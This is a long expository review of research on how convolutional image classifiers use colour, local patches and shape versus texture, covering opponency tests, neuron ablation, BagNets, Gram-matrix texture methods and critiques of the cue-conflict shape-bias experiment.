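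Single-opponent cells respond to large areas of uniform colour. Double-opponent cells respond strongly to colour patterns but weakly or not at all to uniform colour, which makes them useful for finding boundaries. *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship*, a review, cites a study in which double-opponent cells made up 30% of the cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

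The red-minus-green filter described earlier resembles a single-opponent cell. Before ReLU, it gives 2.8 on uniform red and a negative number on green. Reversing the signs in its right-hand column makes it double-opponent. Uniform red now gives 1.4 − 1.4 = 0, while strawberry red on the left and leaf green on the right give 1.4 + 0.7 = 2.1, so the filter detects the edge that disappeared in greyscale.

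The image patches that most strongly activate a neuron can't establish opponency, because they don't show what inhibits it. In later work, Rafegas and Vanrell called a neuron double-opponent if it was selective for two roughly opposite colours, such as blue and yellow. Harris and colleagues object that both colours may simply excite such a neuron.

### How a narrow layer changes opponency

Harris and colleagues tested whether a network's architecture affects how much opponency it learns. They used Retina-Net, a small CNN whose first two convolutional layers stand for the retina. The next zero to four convolutional layers stand for the visual cortex, and two fully connected layers then produce the class scores. According to their earlier paper, *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), every filter is 9 pixels wide, and every convolutional layer has 32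 filters except the second retinal layer. That layer is the bottleneck, and they gave it 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 filters. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 for each combination of bottleneck width and number of cortical layers. Including the control experiments, they trained 2,490 networks.

They showed each network a uniform patch of colour for each degree of the colour wheel, and took the response to a black image as the baseline. They called a neuron hue-opponent if some hues raised its response above the baseline and others lowered it below. They tested for spatial opponency in the same way with greyscale stripes, and counted neurons that passed both tests as double-opponent. This differs from the biological definition, because the double-opponent filter above gives zero for every uniform colour and every grey pattern, and so would fail both tests.

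The share of hue-opponent neurons in the bottleneck layer rose as the layer narrowed, reaching nearly 100% at a width of one filter. In the next layer, the share fell as the bottleneck narrowed, and opponency returned in the layer after that. With wider bottlenecks, up to half of the neurons were non-opponent. The figure of nearly 100% is based on only 50 neurons, ten at each of five depths, because a layer of width 1 contains a single neuron.

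The kind of opponency also varied with the width of the bottleneck. Neurons in narrow bottlenecks mostly responded to extremes of the red, green and blue channels, and green against magenta was the most common pairing. Shallow networks with wide bottlenecks also had neurons that responded most to particular hues, such as orange-red. Harris and colleagues suggest that a tight bottleneck forces the network to encode colour efficiently, which seems plausible when all information about the picture has to pass through one or two maps.

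The control experiments help to separate the effects of training, data and architecture.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on hue opponency |
|---|---|
| random starting weights, no training | no hue-opponent neurons |
| random weights with the mean and variance of trained filters | some, but without the same differences between layers |
| colour channels shuffled at random | the vast majority disappeared, while spatial opponency remained |
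| pictures cut into squares and rearranged | less hue opponency and less spatial opponency |
| photographs of house numbers | less than with CIFAR-10, rising only slightly in narrow bottlenecks |
| pictures encoded as lightness, green–red and blue–yellow | almost the same as with red, green and blue |

Hue opponency therefore depends on training with consistent colours, and networks learn less of it when colour is of little use, as with house numbers. The largest networks in the fifth row were over 90% accurate, so a network can do well at its task with little colour opponency.

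The effect of the bottleneck is less certain outside CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, opponency also increased in the tightest bottlenecks but fell quickly as they widened. These networks classified only 5 to 20% of images correctly. On photographs of six kinds of scene, where accuracy reached 80%, opponent neurons were much more common than on ImageNet, but the contrast between layers appeared only with a bottleneck of width 1.

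Ordinary ImageNet networks have no such bottleneck, yet *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) reports double-opponent colour neurons in ResNets. *Color for object recognition* describes a gradual progression from single- to double-opponent filters. A narrow layer seems to change how much opponency a network learns and where, but opponency doesn't require one.

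Harris (2022), in *Human Processes in Artificial Vision*, found that increasing the percentage of opponent neurons was not enough to make networks consistently more robust to adversarial attacks, which are image changes designed to cause errors.

### From selectivity to effect

A selectivity index measures what activates a neuron, and an opponency test also measures what inhibits it. Neither shows whether the neuron affects the network's answers. In the invented classifier that multiplied colour by zero, a colour neuron would have no effect on them. To measure a neuron's effect, researchers have to intervene, usually by setting its output to zero and checking whether accuracy falls, which is called ablation.

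Experiments on class selectivity give good reason for caution about assuming that selective neurons matter more to the network. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that switching off a single neuron usually barely affects accuracy, and that the damage does not correlate strongly with how selective the neuron is for a class. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing the most class-selective neurons from a fully trained ResNet-50 did less damage than removing neurons at random.

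But overall accuracy can hide a neuron's effect. Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing any one neuron left overall accuracy intact but significantly reduced accuracy on particular classes. Neurons can also be redundant. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that removing two neurons together often does more harm than the sum of removing each separately. It also cites evidence that selectivity did matter in shallow layers, where removing filters selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing unselective ones.

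*A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* (2023) provides the most direct test for colour. The researchers trained VGG16, DenseNet121 and ResNet50 on four fairly small datasets: two drawn from ImageNet, one of birds and one of flowers. They sorted the filters in each network's last block into four groups by colour selectivity and switched off one group at a time. Accuracy tended to fall more when they switched off the more selective groups. Without its most selective filters, DenseNet121 lost 16 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet, more than half of its accuracy on that dataset.

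The largest loss of accuracy in the original networks, 21 points for VGG16 on ten ImageNet classes, came from removing filters with an index of only 0.25 to 0.50. ResNet50 never lost more than 2 points, whichever group of filters was removed. Adding a connection that carried the first block's output directly to the last block made ResNet50 more accurate and increased its losses from ablation to as much as 12 points. Colour-selective filters can therefore matter a great deal to a network's accuracy, but how much depends on its architecture and training data.

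Even a large loss doesn't show that the network depended on the colour itself. If deep neurons combine colour with shape, as Rafegas and Vanrell found, switching off a red-mushroom neuron also removes information about mushroom shape. Repeating the ablation on greyscale pictures would help to check this, because switching off a neuron that contributes only colour should make little difference there.

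Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, reduced this problem by using networks that partly separate colour from shape. He built versions of AlexNet with two parallel streams of convolutional layers that meet only at the fully connected layers, and trained 16 of them on ImageNet from random weights. In 12 of them, one stream's first-layer filters were significantly more colour selective than the other's. In the fourth and fifth layers, this was true of all 16. Filters in the colour-selective stream also tended to respond to coarser patterns.

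Deleting the colour-related stream lowered accuracy on living things such as animals, while deleting the shape-related stream lowered it on both living and non-living things. This fits the results of channel swaps, which lowered accuracy on many dog breeds but barely changed it for tractors and trams. The streams were not fully separated, so deleting the colour-related stream also removed some information about patterns.

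*Linking in Style* (2024) individually altered each of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 and generated pictures of what the changes represented. Altering some of them changed the probability of the original class by more than 0.15 on average. These neurons could represent a recognisable property, such as colour or the length of an animal's snout, and altering one could change the predicted class.

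*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring an interpretation of a neuron to be complete, falsifiable and relevant to what the network does. Using ablation, artificial stimuli, natural photographs and changes to the input, the researchers identified five neurons that met all three criteria across a ResNet50 and two vision transformers. Some were excited by a particular range of colours and others were inhibited by one. These examples show that such neurons exist, but not how many of a network's colour-selective neurons would pass the same tests.

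## How far small image patches can go

A greyscale photograph of a cat still contains both the fur and the outline. To find out whether a classifier needs the outline, researchers have tested how well it can classify images from small patches, or from a description that omits where things are. It can do surprisingly well on ImageNet, but it is harder to establish whether ordinary CNNs work this way.

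### The Gram matrix

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a texture by how strongly the features of a trained CNN, VGG-19, occur together. For a layer whose activation maps have M positions each, let F(i,k) be the value of map i at position k. The Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of maps:

G(i,j) = F(i,1) × F(j,1) + F(i,2) × F(j,2) + … + F(i,M) × F(j,M)

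An entry is large when both maps have high values at the same positions. The sum runs over all positions, so their order doesn't matter.

As an invented example, take a layer with two maps and four positions. Map 1 responds to stripes and map 2 to orange.

| Image | Map 1 (stripes) | Map 2 (orange) | G(1,1) | G(2,2) | G(1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange stripes | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 3, 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
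| same patches, rearranged | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| orange beside the stripes | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Rearranging the patches leaves the matrix unchanged, so the matrix doesn't record where in the picture a tiger's coat is. But moving the orange off the stripes reduces G(1,2) to zero, so the matrix does distinguish the coat from grey stripes on an orange wall.

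To generate a new texture, Gatys and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a photograph. When they matched enough layers, the results were almost indistinguishable from many natural textures. When the photograph showed an object, the result kept small pieces of the object but lost their overall arrangement. Matching more layers made the pieces larger.

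They then trained a classifier to name ImageNet objects from Gram matrices. The classifier was linear, meaning it only multiplied each entry by a weight and added up the results. With Gram matrices from the last pooling layer, its top five guesses included the correct label for 87.7% of the validation images, compared with 88.6% for the full VGG-19. Gatys and colleagues suggest this is expected, because an object's label doesn't depend on where the object is in the picture.

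Geirhos and colleagues cite this result as a sign that local information may be enough for ImageNet, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Each value in VGG-19's last pooling layer has a receptive field 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. If a filter there responded to the whole outline of a cat, the Gram matrix would lose the cat's position but could still record that the outline was present. The classifier can do without the positions of deep features, but those features may contain global shape. To exclude global shape, researchers have to restrict the receptive fields.

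### BagNet

Brendel and Bethge built networks with this restriction, called BagNets, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). The name comes from an older image recognition method that counted small visual features and ignored their positions, much as one might classify a document by counting its words. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace many of the 3×3 filters. A 1×1 filter doesn't combine neighbouring positions, so the receptive fields stay small. Brendel and Bethge made versions limited to patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

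A BagNet turns each patch into 2,048 numbers and uses them to score every class, without using the rest of the picture. It then averages each class's scores over all the patches and chooses the class with the highest average. Suppose four patches score 3, 2, 1 and 0 for tabby cat, and 1, 2, 1 and 0 for grey fox. The averages are 1.5 and 1, so the BagNet chooses tabby cat. Rearranging the patches would not change the answer. Brendel and Bethge note that five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an actual bicycle.

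The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The top-five figures and ResNet-50's top-one figure come from Geirhos and colleagues. The BagNets' top-one figures come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). Brendel and Bethge's own top-five figures are slightly higher, at 80.5% for 17-pixel patches and 87.6% for 33-pixel patches.

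| Network | Patch width | Share of the image in one patch | Top-five accuracy | Top-one accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% | 55.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | whole image | 92.9% | 76.1% |

BagNet-17 does about as well as AlexNet, although each of its patches covers less than 1% of the image. Top-five accuracy, the usual measure, understates the gap between the BagNets and ResNet-50. BagNet-33 reaches 93% of ResNet-50's top-five accuracy but only 80% of its top-one accuracy. Small patches are probably often enough to narrow the choice to a few similar classes, but not to identify the right one.

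Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches produced an answer. Fingers in front of a greenish background counted as strong evidence for a tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photos. The model relied on beaks to identify flamingos, which led to confusion with storks. Text counted as evidence for a book jacket, even on a T-shirt.

BagNets exclude the overall arrangement of an object, but a 33-pixel patch may easily contain an eye or a beak. A beak has a contour, so these patches contain local shape as well as texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore went further than the BagNet results allow when they concluded that ImageNet recognition could in principle work "through texture recognition alone".

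### Do ordinary networks work like BagNets?

A cue is sufficient if some classifier can do the task with that cue alone, but another network may still rely on different cues, or on several. BagNets show that small patches are sufficient for much of ImageNet, though not for a version with repainted textures, on which BagNets do far worse. Showing that ResNet-50 uses only small patches would require tests of ResNet-50 itself.

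Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with several ordinary networks. The class scores of BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 correlated with those of VGG-16 at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88. Brendel and Bethge treat this as only a first hint, since it doesn't show how either network arrived at its scores. BagNet-33 and the ordinary networks also tended to do badly on the same classes, but some classes may be hard for any classifier.

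A better test measures whether distant parts of the image interact. In a BagNet, if hiding an ear lowers the tabby score by 1 and hiding a distant paw lowers it by 2, hiding both must lower it by 3. The effects need not add up this way in a network whose score depends on how the ear and the paw fit together. Brendel and Bethge covered about a quarter of each image with separate squares, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the individual drops in score with the drop when all the squares were covered. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

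They also used BagNets to find the 100 most important squares of 8×8 pixels in each image, about an eighth of the picture, and hid them from other networks. With squares chosen by BagNet-17, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. Hiding these squares lowered the probability more than hiding those chosen by four standard methods that had access to the tested network. BagNets and ordinary networks therefore depend on many of the same parts of the image. But hiding an eye would also harm a network that relied on the eye's position, so this test gives little evidence about whether ordinary networks use the arrangement of parts.

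Brendel and Bethge also tested VGG-16 on scrambled images made by matching Gram matrices. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images much harder to recognise. This is good evidence that VGG-16 can often classify images without an intact outline. The finding may not apply to newer designs, because the method for making the images doesn't work with ResNets or DenseNets. On the whole, VGG-16 behaves much like a BagNet, but the evidence that deeper networks do too is weaker.

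### Silhouettes with altered outlines

Baker and colleagues removed texture to test what kind of shape a CNN could still use. They gave VGG-19 black silhouettes of 40 objects on a white background. Its top five labels included the correct one for 20 of them, 13 of the 20 man-made objects but only 7 of the 20 animals. The total fell to nine when the silhouettes were red and to seven when they were white on black, although the contours were the same. VGG-19 succeeded with only two of a separate set of 40 outline drawings.

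Some of VGG-19's errors suggested that it was responding to small stretches of contour. One silhouette showed a bear with its curves simplified into mostly straight lines. People still saw a bear, but the network's guesses included a warplane, a stretcher and a studio couch, which have straight edges like those in the silhouette but otherwise look little like a bear.

To test this idea, Baker and colleagues made two altered versions of each of six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. In one, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local contours. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a saw-toothed edge.

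| Silhouettes | VGG-19: correct label in top five | People: correct after one second | People: correct with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| jagged edges | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

VGG-19 failed on only one of the rearranged silhouettes, a shirt, for which it suggested a sweatshirt. For the jagged silhouettes, it often suggested curly-haired dogs. Baker and colleagues conclude that CNNs have access to local shape but not to global shape.

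The first half of that conclusion is well supported and fits the earlier silhouette results of Kubilius and colleagues. The second half is too strong for six pictures and one network. VGG-19 gave the correct label a probability 2.26 times higher on average when the parts were in place than when they were rearranged. A jagged edge also adds misleading local evidence as well as removing the original contour, so the network could have had some access to the overall shape and still chosen the wrong label because of the jagged edge.

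### Evidence that networks can learn arrangement

Later studies also rearrange pieces of an image to measure reliance on shape, but this can damage the pieces and create false edges where they meet. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided these problems by scrambling the activation maps inside the network.

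They first trained base networks with receptive fields between 11 and 227 pixels wide. They then froze each base network's weights and trained a second network on its output. This second network could combine features from across the whole image. If the arrangement of features was useless, the second network should have gained little from doing so, and scrambling the features' positions should have made little difference.

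Farahat and colleagues tested the follow-up network on two sets of photographs, ImageNet and a set of 50 kinds of animal, and on Sketchy, a collection of 75,471 drawings in 125 classes. For base networks with small receptive fields, it raised accuracy considerably on the drawings but only a little on the photographs. A follow-up network that couldn't combine neighbouring positions brought only a slight gain, so the extra layers alone don't explain the improvement. When the follow-up network was trained on features in a fixed scrambled order, the gain on the drawings shrank and the gain on the photographs disappeared. The networks had therefore learned something from the arrangement of the features, even on ImageNet, though not much.

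The effect of scrambling varied greatly between classes. Farahat and colleagues scrambled the features at test time and divided each class's F1 score, which counts both missed examples and false alarms, by its score before scrambling. With the 11-pixel base network, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across the ImageNet classes that the network had originally classified well, and it was at least 0.61 for all the animal classes among them. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras were among the least affected classes, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. A field of rapeseed looks much the same after scrambling, but scrambling breaks up the arrangement of a horse in front of a cart.

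These experiments contradict the idea that CNNs cannot learn spatial relations. They don't show how much an ordinary ResNet-50 uses them, because the base networks' small receptive fields left more of the relations for the follow-up network to learn. The relations also seem to cover only a limited distance. Even on the drawings, widening the base network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels, about 4% of the image's area, helped little. Farahat and colleagues conclude that CNNs combine small features into medium-sized ones but do not use the global shape of objects. They suggest that medium-sized features are the most useful for classification, because tiny ones occur in too many classes and very large ones vary too much between images.

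Doshi and colleagues tested already trained networks on pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it recognises both pictures, so it cannot succeed by always giving the same answer to the same pieces. Guessing at random among the nine categories would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs.

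The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. ResNet-50 therefore seems to use more information about how the pieces are arranged than a BagNet can, though it still fails on most pairs. Inside ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar activations than two made of different pieces, up to the last layer. The pictures are computer-generated paintings in black on grey, and this unfamiliar style may account for some of the failures.

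Some newer networks do much better. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels recognised both pictures in 23.6% of pairs, while SigLIP, a transformer trained on images paired with text, did so in 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same (76.4% and 75.0%), so a network's ImageNet score is a poor guide to whether it can use the arrangement of an object's parts.

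## Images with one object's shape and another's texture

Rearranging or hiding parts of a picture can show what a network can do without them, but not which cue it follows when two cues point to different classes. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat" and CNNs mostly answered "elephant", and this became the standard evidence that CNNs prefer texture. Later researchers have criticised both the pictures and the scoring, and Kim and colleagues have built a replacement test.

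### The preliminary tests

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 colour photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories were five animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and aeroplane) and six everyday objects (chair, clock, knife, bottle, oven and keyboard). They made a greyscale copy and a black silhouette of each photograph, and used standard edge-detection software to make an outline drawing. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur, while those for man-made objects were often pictures crowded with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles.

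People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a flash of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click one of 16 category icons. The noise was meant to limit the brain's feedback processing, which ordinary CNNs lack. AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classified the same pictures, with the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels grouped into the 16 categories.

People and networks recognised almost all the original photographs, greyscale copies and textures. For the photographs and textures, this was partly because the researchers had replaced any picture that one of the four networks got wrong. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on outline drawings. Networks that depend on texture would produce this result, but so would networks that depend on shape and had never seen a silhouette. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this problem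 of domain shift, and used pictures in the main experiment that contain both shape and texture and look more like photographs.

### How the conflicting pictures were made

They used style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge had developed from their method for generating textures. It takes two pictures, one for the content (here, the object) and one for the style (here, the texture), and adjusts the pixels of a third picture to make this sum as small as possible:

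a × (difference from the object picture in activations) + b × (difference from the texture picture in Gram matrices)

The activations come from a trained CNN. The first term compares them position by position, so it preserves the layout of the cat. The second compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly features occur together but not where, so it adds the texture of the elephant's skin. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two terms.

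Pairing 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories gives 256 pairs. The researchers made five pictures for each pair, 1,280 in all, out of 7,680 possible combinations of their photographs and textures. In 80 of the pictures, the shape and texture came from the same category (a bicycle with a bicycle texture, for example), so they conflicted only in the other 1,200.

Across nine experiments, 97 people made 48,560 judgements, and each person took part in only one experiment. Only ten people did the main conflict test, each judging all 1,280 pictures. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. They were asked to click on the category they saw and told there was no right or wrong answer.

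### What people and networks answered

The table covers only answers that matched one of the two cues.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50's response to the cat with elephant skin shows that texture can override shape. The network recognised the original photograph as a tabby. For the elephant skin alone, its top three labels were Indian elephant (81.4%), indri (a kind of lemur, 10.3%) and black swan (8.2%). For the combined image, it gave the same three labels in the same order, with Indian elephant at 63.9%.

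Geirhos and colleagues also found a similar preference for texture in a deeper network, a wider one and a compressed one. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, also relied more on texture than on shape, so the cause can't be specific to ImageNet. The preference isn't built into CNNs either, because retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with repainted textures reversed it.

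A network that classifies images by texture can still retain information about shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained simple classifiers to identify the shape and texture categories of each conflicting image from the activations of networks trained on ImageNet. At the end of ResNet-50's convolutional layers, the classifiers identified the texture correctly for 80.9% of images and the shape for 66.2%, where chance was 6.25%. In AlexNet, they identified shape more often than texture, 77.9% against 65.6%. Both networks' own answers still mostly matched the texture.

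### The shape bias score

The percentages for shape in the table above are shape bias scores, the measure that most later studies adopted:

shape bias score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A score of 0.5 means that the network's answers match the shape and the texture equally often. The score leaves out answers that match neither, such as "boat" for the cat with elephant skin.

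This removes a lot of data. Hermann and colleagues reported shape and texture answers separately, as percentages of all the conflicting pictures. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Network | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 28.2% |
| VGG-16 | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
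| Inception-ResNet v2 | 15.1% | 50.2% | 34.7% | 23.1% |

ResNet-50's score is calculated from about 60% of the pictures. Texture answers still outnumber shape answers by four to one, so leaving out the other pictures did not create the preference for texture. AlexNet's score is well below the 42.9% that Geirhos and colleagues found with a separately trained copy, which suggests that small differences between scores shouldn't be taken too seriously.

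The score causes more problems when researchers use it to compare networks. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that gets the shape right for 8% of pictures and the texture right for 2%, and another that gets 80% and 20%. Both score 0.8, because 8/(8 + 2) and 80/(80 + 20) are equal, but on 1,000 pictures the first network would recognise a cue in only 100 and the second in all of them.

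The same problem appears in real results. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to identify the angle by which a picture had been rotated, then retrained only its last layer to name ImageNet objects. Its shape bias score was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on object labels throughout. The score was higher mainly because the network gave fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%), while the share of shape answers was almost the same (14.2% against 13.5%). The network was worse at recognising textures, and more than half of its answers matched neither cue.

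Kim and colleagues also object to grouping the 1,000 labels into 16 categories. If a network's top three labels are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit isn't among the 16, the test records "cat" even though the network's first answer, rabbit, was wrong. Averaged over many ImageNet networks, accuracy on the conflicting pictures was 20% for shape and 30% for texture with the 16 categories, but only 4% and 21% with all 1,000 labels. The restriction makes little difference to the balance between the cues for ResNet-50, whose share of texture answers is 0.78 with the 16 categories and a little over 0.80 with all 1,000 labels.

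### Texture in the background

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the experiment: the texture covers the background as well as the object, the texture pictures contain more than texture, and the icons people clicked on may have steered them towards shape. The evidence is strongest for the first objection.

Style transfer spreads texture across the whole image because the Gram matrix sums over every position, so a patch of elephant skin surrounded by plain white would not match a picture filled with skin. The cat occupies only part of the frame. Burgert and colleagues argue that a CNN, which adds up local evidence from across the image, will therefore receive far more evidence for the elephant, whether it generally prefers shape or texture.

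Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, changed the images without changing the network. When they replaced the background with white but kept the texture on the object, the shape bias score of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. When they gradually blended the original background back in, the preference for texture rose linearly with the background's strength.

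In the table, the last column multiplies the other two to give shape answers as a percentage of all pictures.

| Change to the pictures | Shape bias score | Pictures answered by either cue | Shape answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% |
| landscape as background | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32% |
| white background | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% |
| white background, cut-off objects left out | 72.8% | 66.5% | 48% |
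| white background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% |
| white background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% |

Shrinking the object favours shape because the textured area shrinks faster than the outline. Halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but quarters its area. The last row shows the weakness of the score again. When the object shrinks from 50% to 25% size, the score rises slightly while shape answers fall from 50% to 38% of the pictures, because the network recognises both cues less often.

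White backgrounds remove an unfair advantage, but they also make the outline stand out more sharply, which somewhat favours shape. The landscape version avoids a plain white surround and still gives a score above 50%, but nobody has established what a neutral background would be. The safest conclusion is that a ResNet-50 can score above or below 50%, depending on how much of the picture each cue occupies.

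Wolff and Wolff found the same dependence in networks they trained themselves on artificial pictures. They used three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles, and each class combined two of these ten features on a black background. After training a ResNet-18 to recognise five such classes, they showed it new combinations, for example a plus sign from one class beside a blue circle from another, and recorded which class it chose. The network more often chose the class whose feature covered more pixels. When they made the large features small and the small ones large, the order of preference reversed, and none of colour, texture or shape had an advantage of its own.

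Besides the effect of size, the network followed the blue circle less often when the circle's hue varied during training, when its colour was closer to that of the green circle, or when it was missing from some of the pictures in its class. Wolff and Wolff sum this up as preference equals signal minus noise, which is a rough guide and not a formula for calculation. The result is hard to apply directly to ImageNet because it isn't obvious how to count the pixels that belong to a shape in a photograph. But it does show that a preference for texture can come from the pictures, even if the network has no general bias towards texture.

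### Familiar and unfamiliar shapes

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, changed both the task and the pictures. They used the three-picture test that Ritter and colleagues had borrowed from psychology, but the second picture matched the first in shape and the third matched it in texture. When psychologists give this test to children, the texture stays within the object's outline.

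As before, the network's choice was the match whose representation was more similar to that of the first picture. Every trial therefore counted as a choice of shape or texture, and no answers had to be discarded.

On the original conflicting pictures, this method showed an even stronger preference for texture, with ResNet-50 choosing the shape match in only about 2% of trials. As the background was faded to white in six steps, every network's share of shape choices rose. With no background texture, ResNet-50 chose shape slightly more often than texture, while two vision transformers and a network trained on video from a child's head camera chose shape in 70 to 80% of trials.

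An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also strongly preferred shape, which casts doubt on these figures. The two pictures with matching shapes came from the same photograph and had the same outline in the same place, so many of their pixels coincided. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions. The preference for shape became more variable but remained above chance in every network and at every size. This reduces the concern about overlapping pixels, but the outlines were still copies of each other, and matching two copies of one cat's outline is easier than recognising that two different cats have the same kind of shape.

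The last experiment combined 16 simple invented shapes with 16 textures from a photographic album, on white backgrounds. It is the closest of the three to the test for children, and its results are the least consistent. All the networks preferred shape when the objects were small and aligned. As the objects got larger, most networks chose texture more often, and some preferred it at the largest sizes. Overall, the networks chose shape less often than they had with familiar objects. When the objects were in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 stayed near chance, while the one trained on ImageNet chose shape more often, so training had apparently made the network more sensitive to unfamiliar shapes.

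These findings limit the original result rather than reverse it. Geirhos and colleagues had also filled silhouettes with conflicting textures on a white background, and found that the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Wolff and Wolff point out that a filled silhouette lacks the contours inside the object, such as the line of a cat's leg against its body, whereas style transfer preserves many of them. Tartaglini and colleagues add that a piece cut from another photograph can include recognisable parts of the other object. Whether a network prefers shape on a white background therefore depends on how the texture was applied.

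### What the texture pictures contain

A picture of crowded bottles counts as a texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, but it also contains many bottle shapes. If a network answers "bottle" when shown a bear covered in pieces of bottle, it may be responding to the curve of a bottle's neck or shoulder. Burgert and colleagues show a boat with the texture of chairs, in which parts of the chairs are still visible. They note that style transfer also carries over colour. A "texture" answer can therefore be due to texture, colour, local shape or some mixture of them.

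To look for this mixing, Kim and colleagues compared how well many networks recognised each category in the conflicting pictures, in silhouettes and in edges. If style transfer separated the cues properly, accuracy on the shape cue should correlate with accuracy on both silhouettes and edges, and accuracy on the texture cue should correlate with neither. Instead, accuracy on the shape cue correlated mainly with accuracy on edges, and accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on the shape pictures. These correlations can have other causes, since some categories may be easy to recognise in any form, but they fit the mixing visible in the pictures.

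The method also doesn't guarantee that both cues will be visible. A keyboard with elephant texture no longer looks like a keyboard, and a bear with the texture of clocks is hard to find. Geirhos and colleagues had noticed that many of the pictures seemed hard to recognise for both people and networks. Hermann and colleagues point out that the pictures aren't independent of the networks being tested either, because style transfer relies on the features of a CNN trained on ImageNet. Style transfer may preserve the details such networks use and lose some that people use.

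### How far the human figure can be trusted

The contrast with people, which made the result striking, is less certain than the 95.9% suggests. People answered by clicking on icons that, according to Burgert and colleagues, showed the categories as silhouettes. Someone who noticed both a cat and elephant skin had to choose between a small outline of a cat and one of an elephant. Tartaglini and colleagues also suspect that the icons encouraged people to choose by shape. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with words instead of icons, so the size of the effect is unknown.

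Two control experiments with ten people each give some indication of what people could see. In one, people told to ignore texture and click on the shape answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions. In the other, people told to ignore shape and click on the texture still often chose the shape category. Hermann and colleagues calculated from the data that this second group identified the texture correctly in only 14.2% of pictures, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing.

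Geirhos and colleagues take this as a sign that people find it extremely hard to ignore shape. It could equally mean that people couldn't identify the textures in a fifth of a second. Kim and colleagues showed 22 people examples of each category, then asked them to name both cues in the conflicting pictures. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. If people had trouble identifying the textures, the human shape bias score partly measures how recognisable each cue is to them. All 48 textures were chosen because the networks recognised them before style transfer, but no similar check ensured that people could recognise them afterwards.

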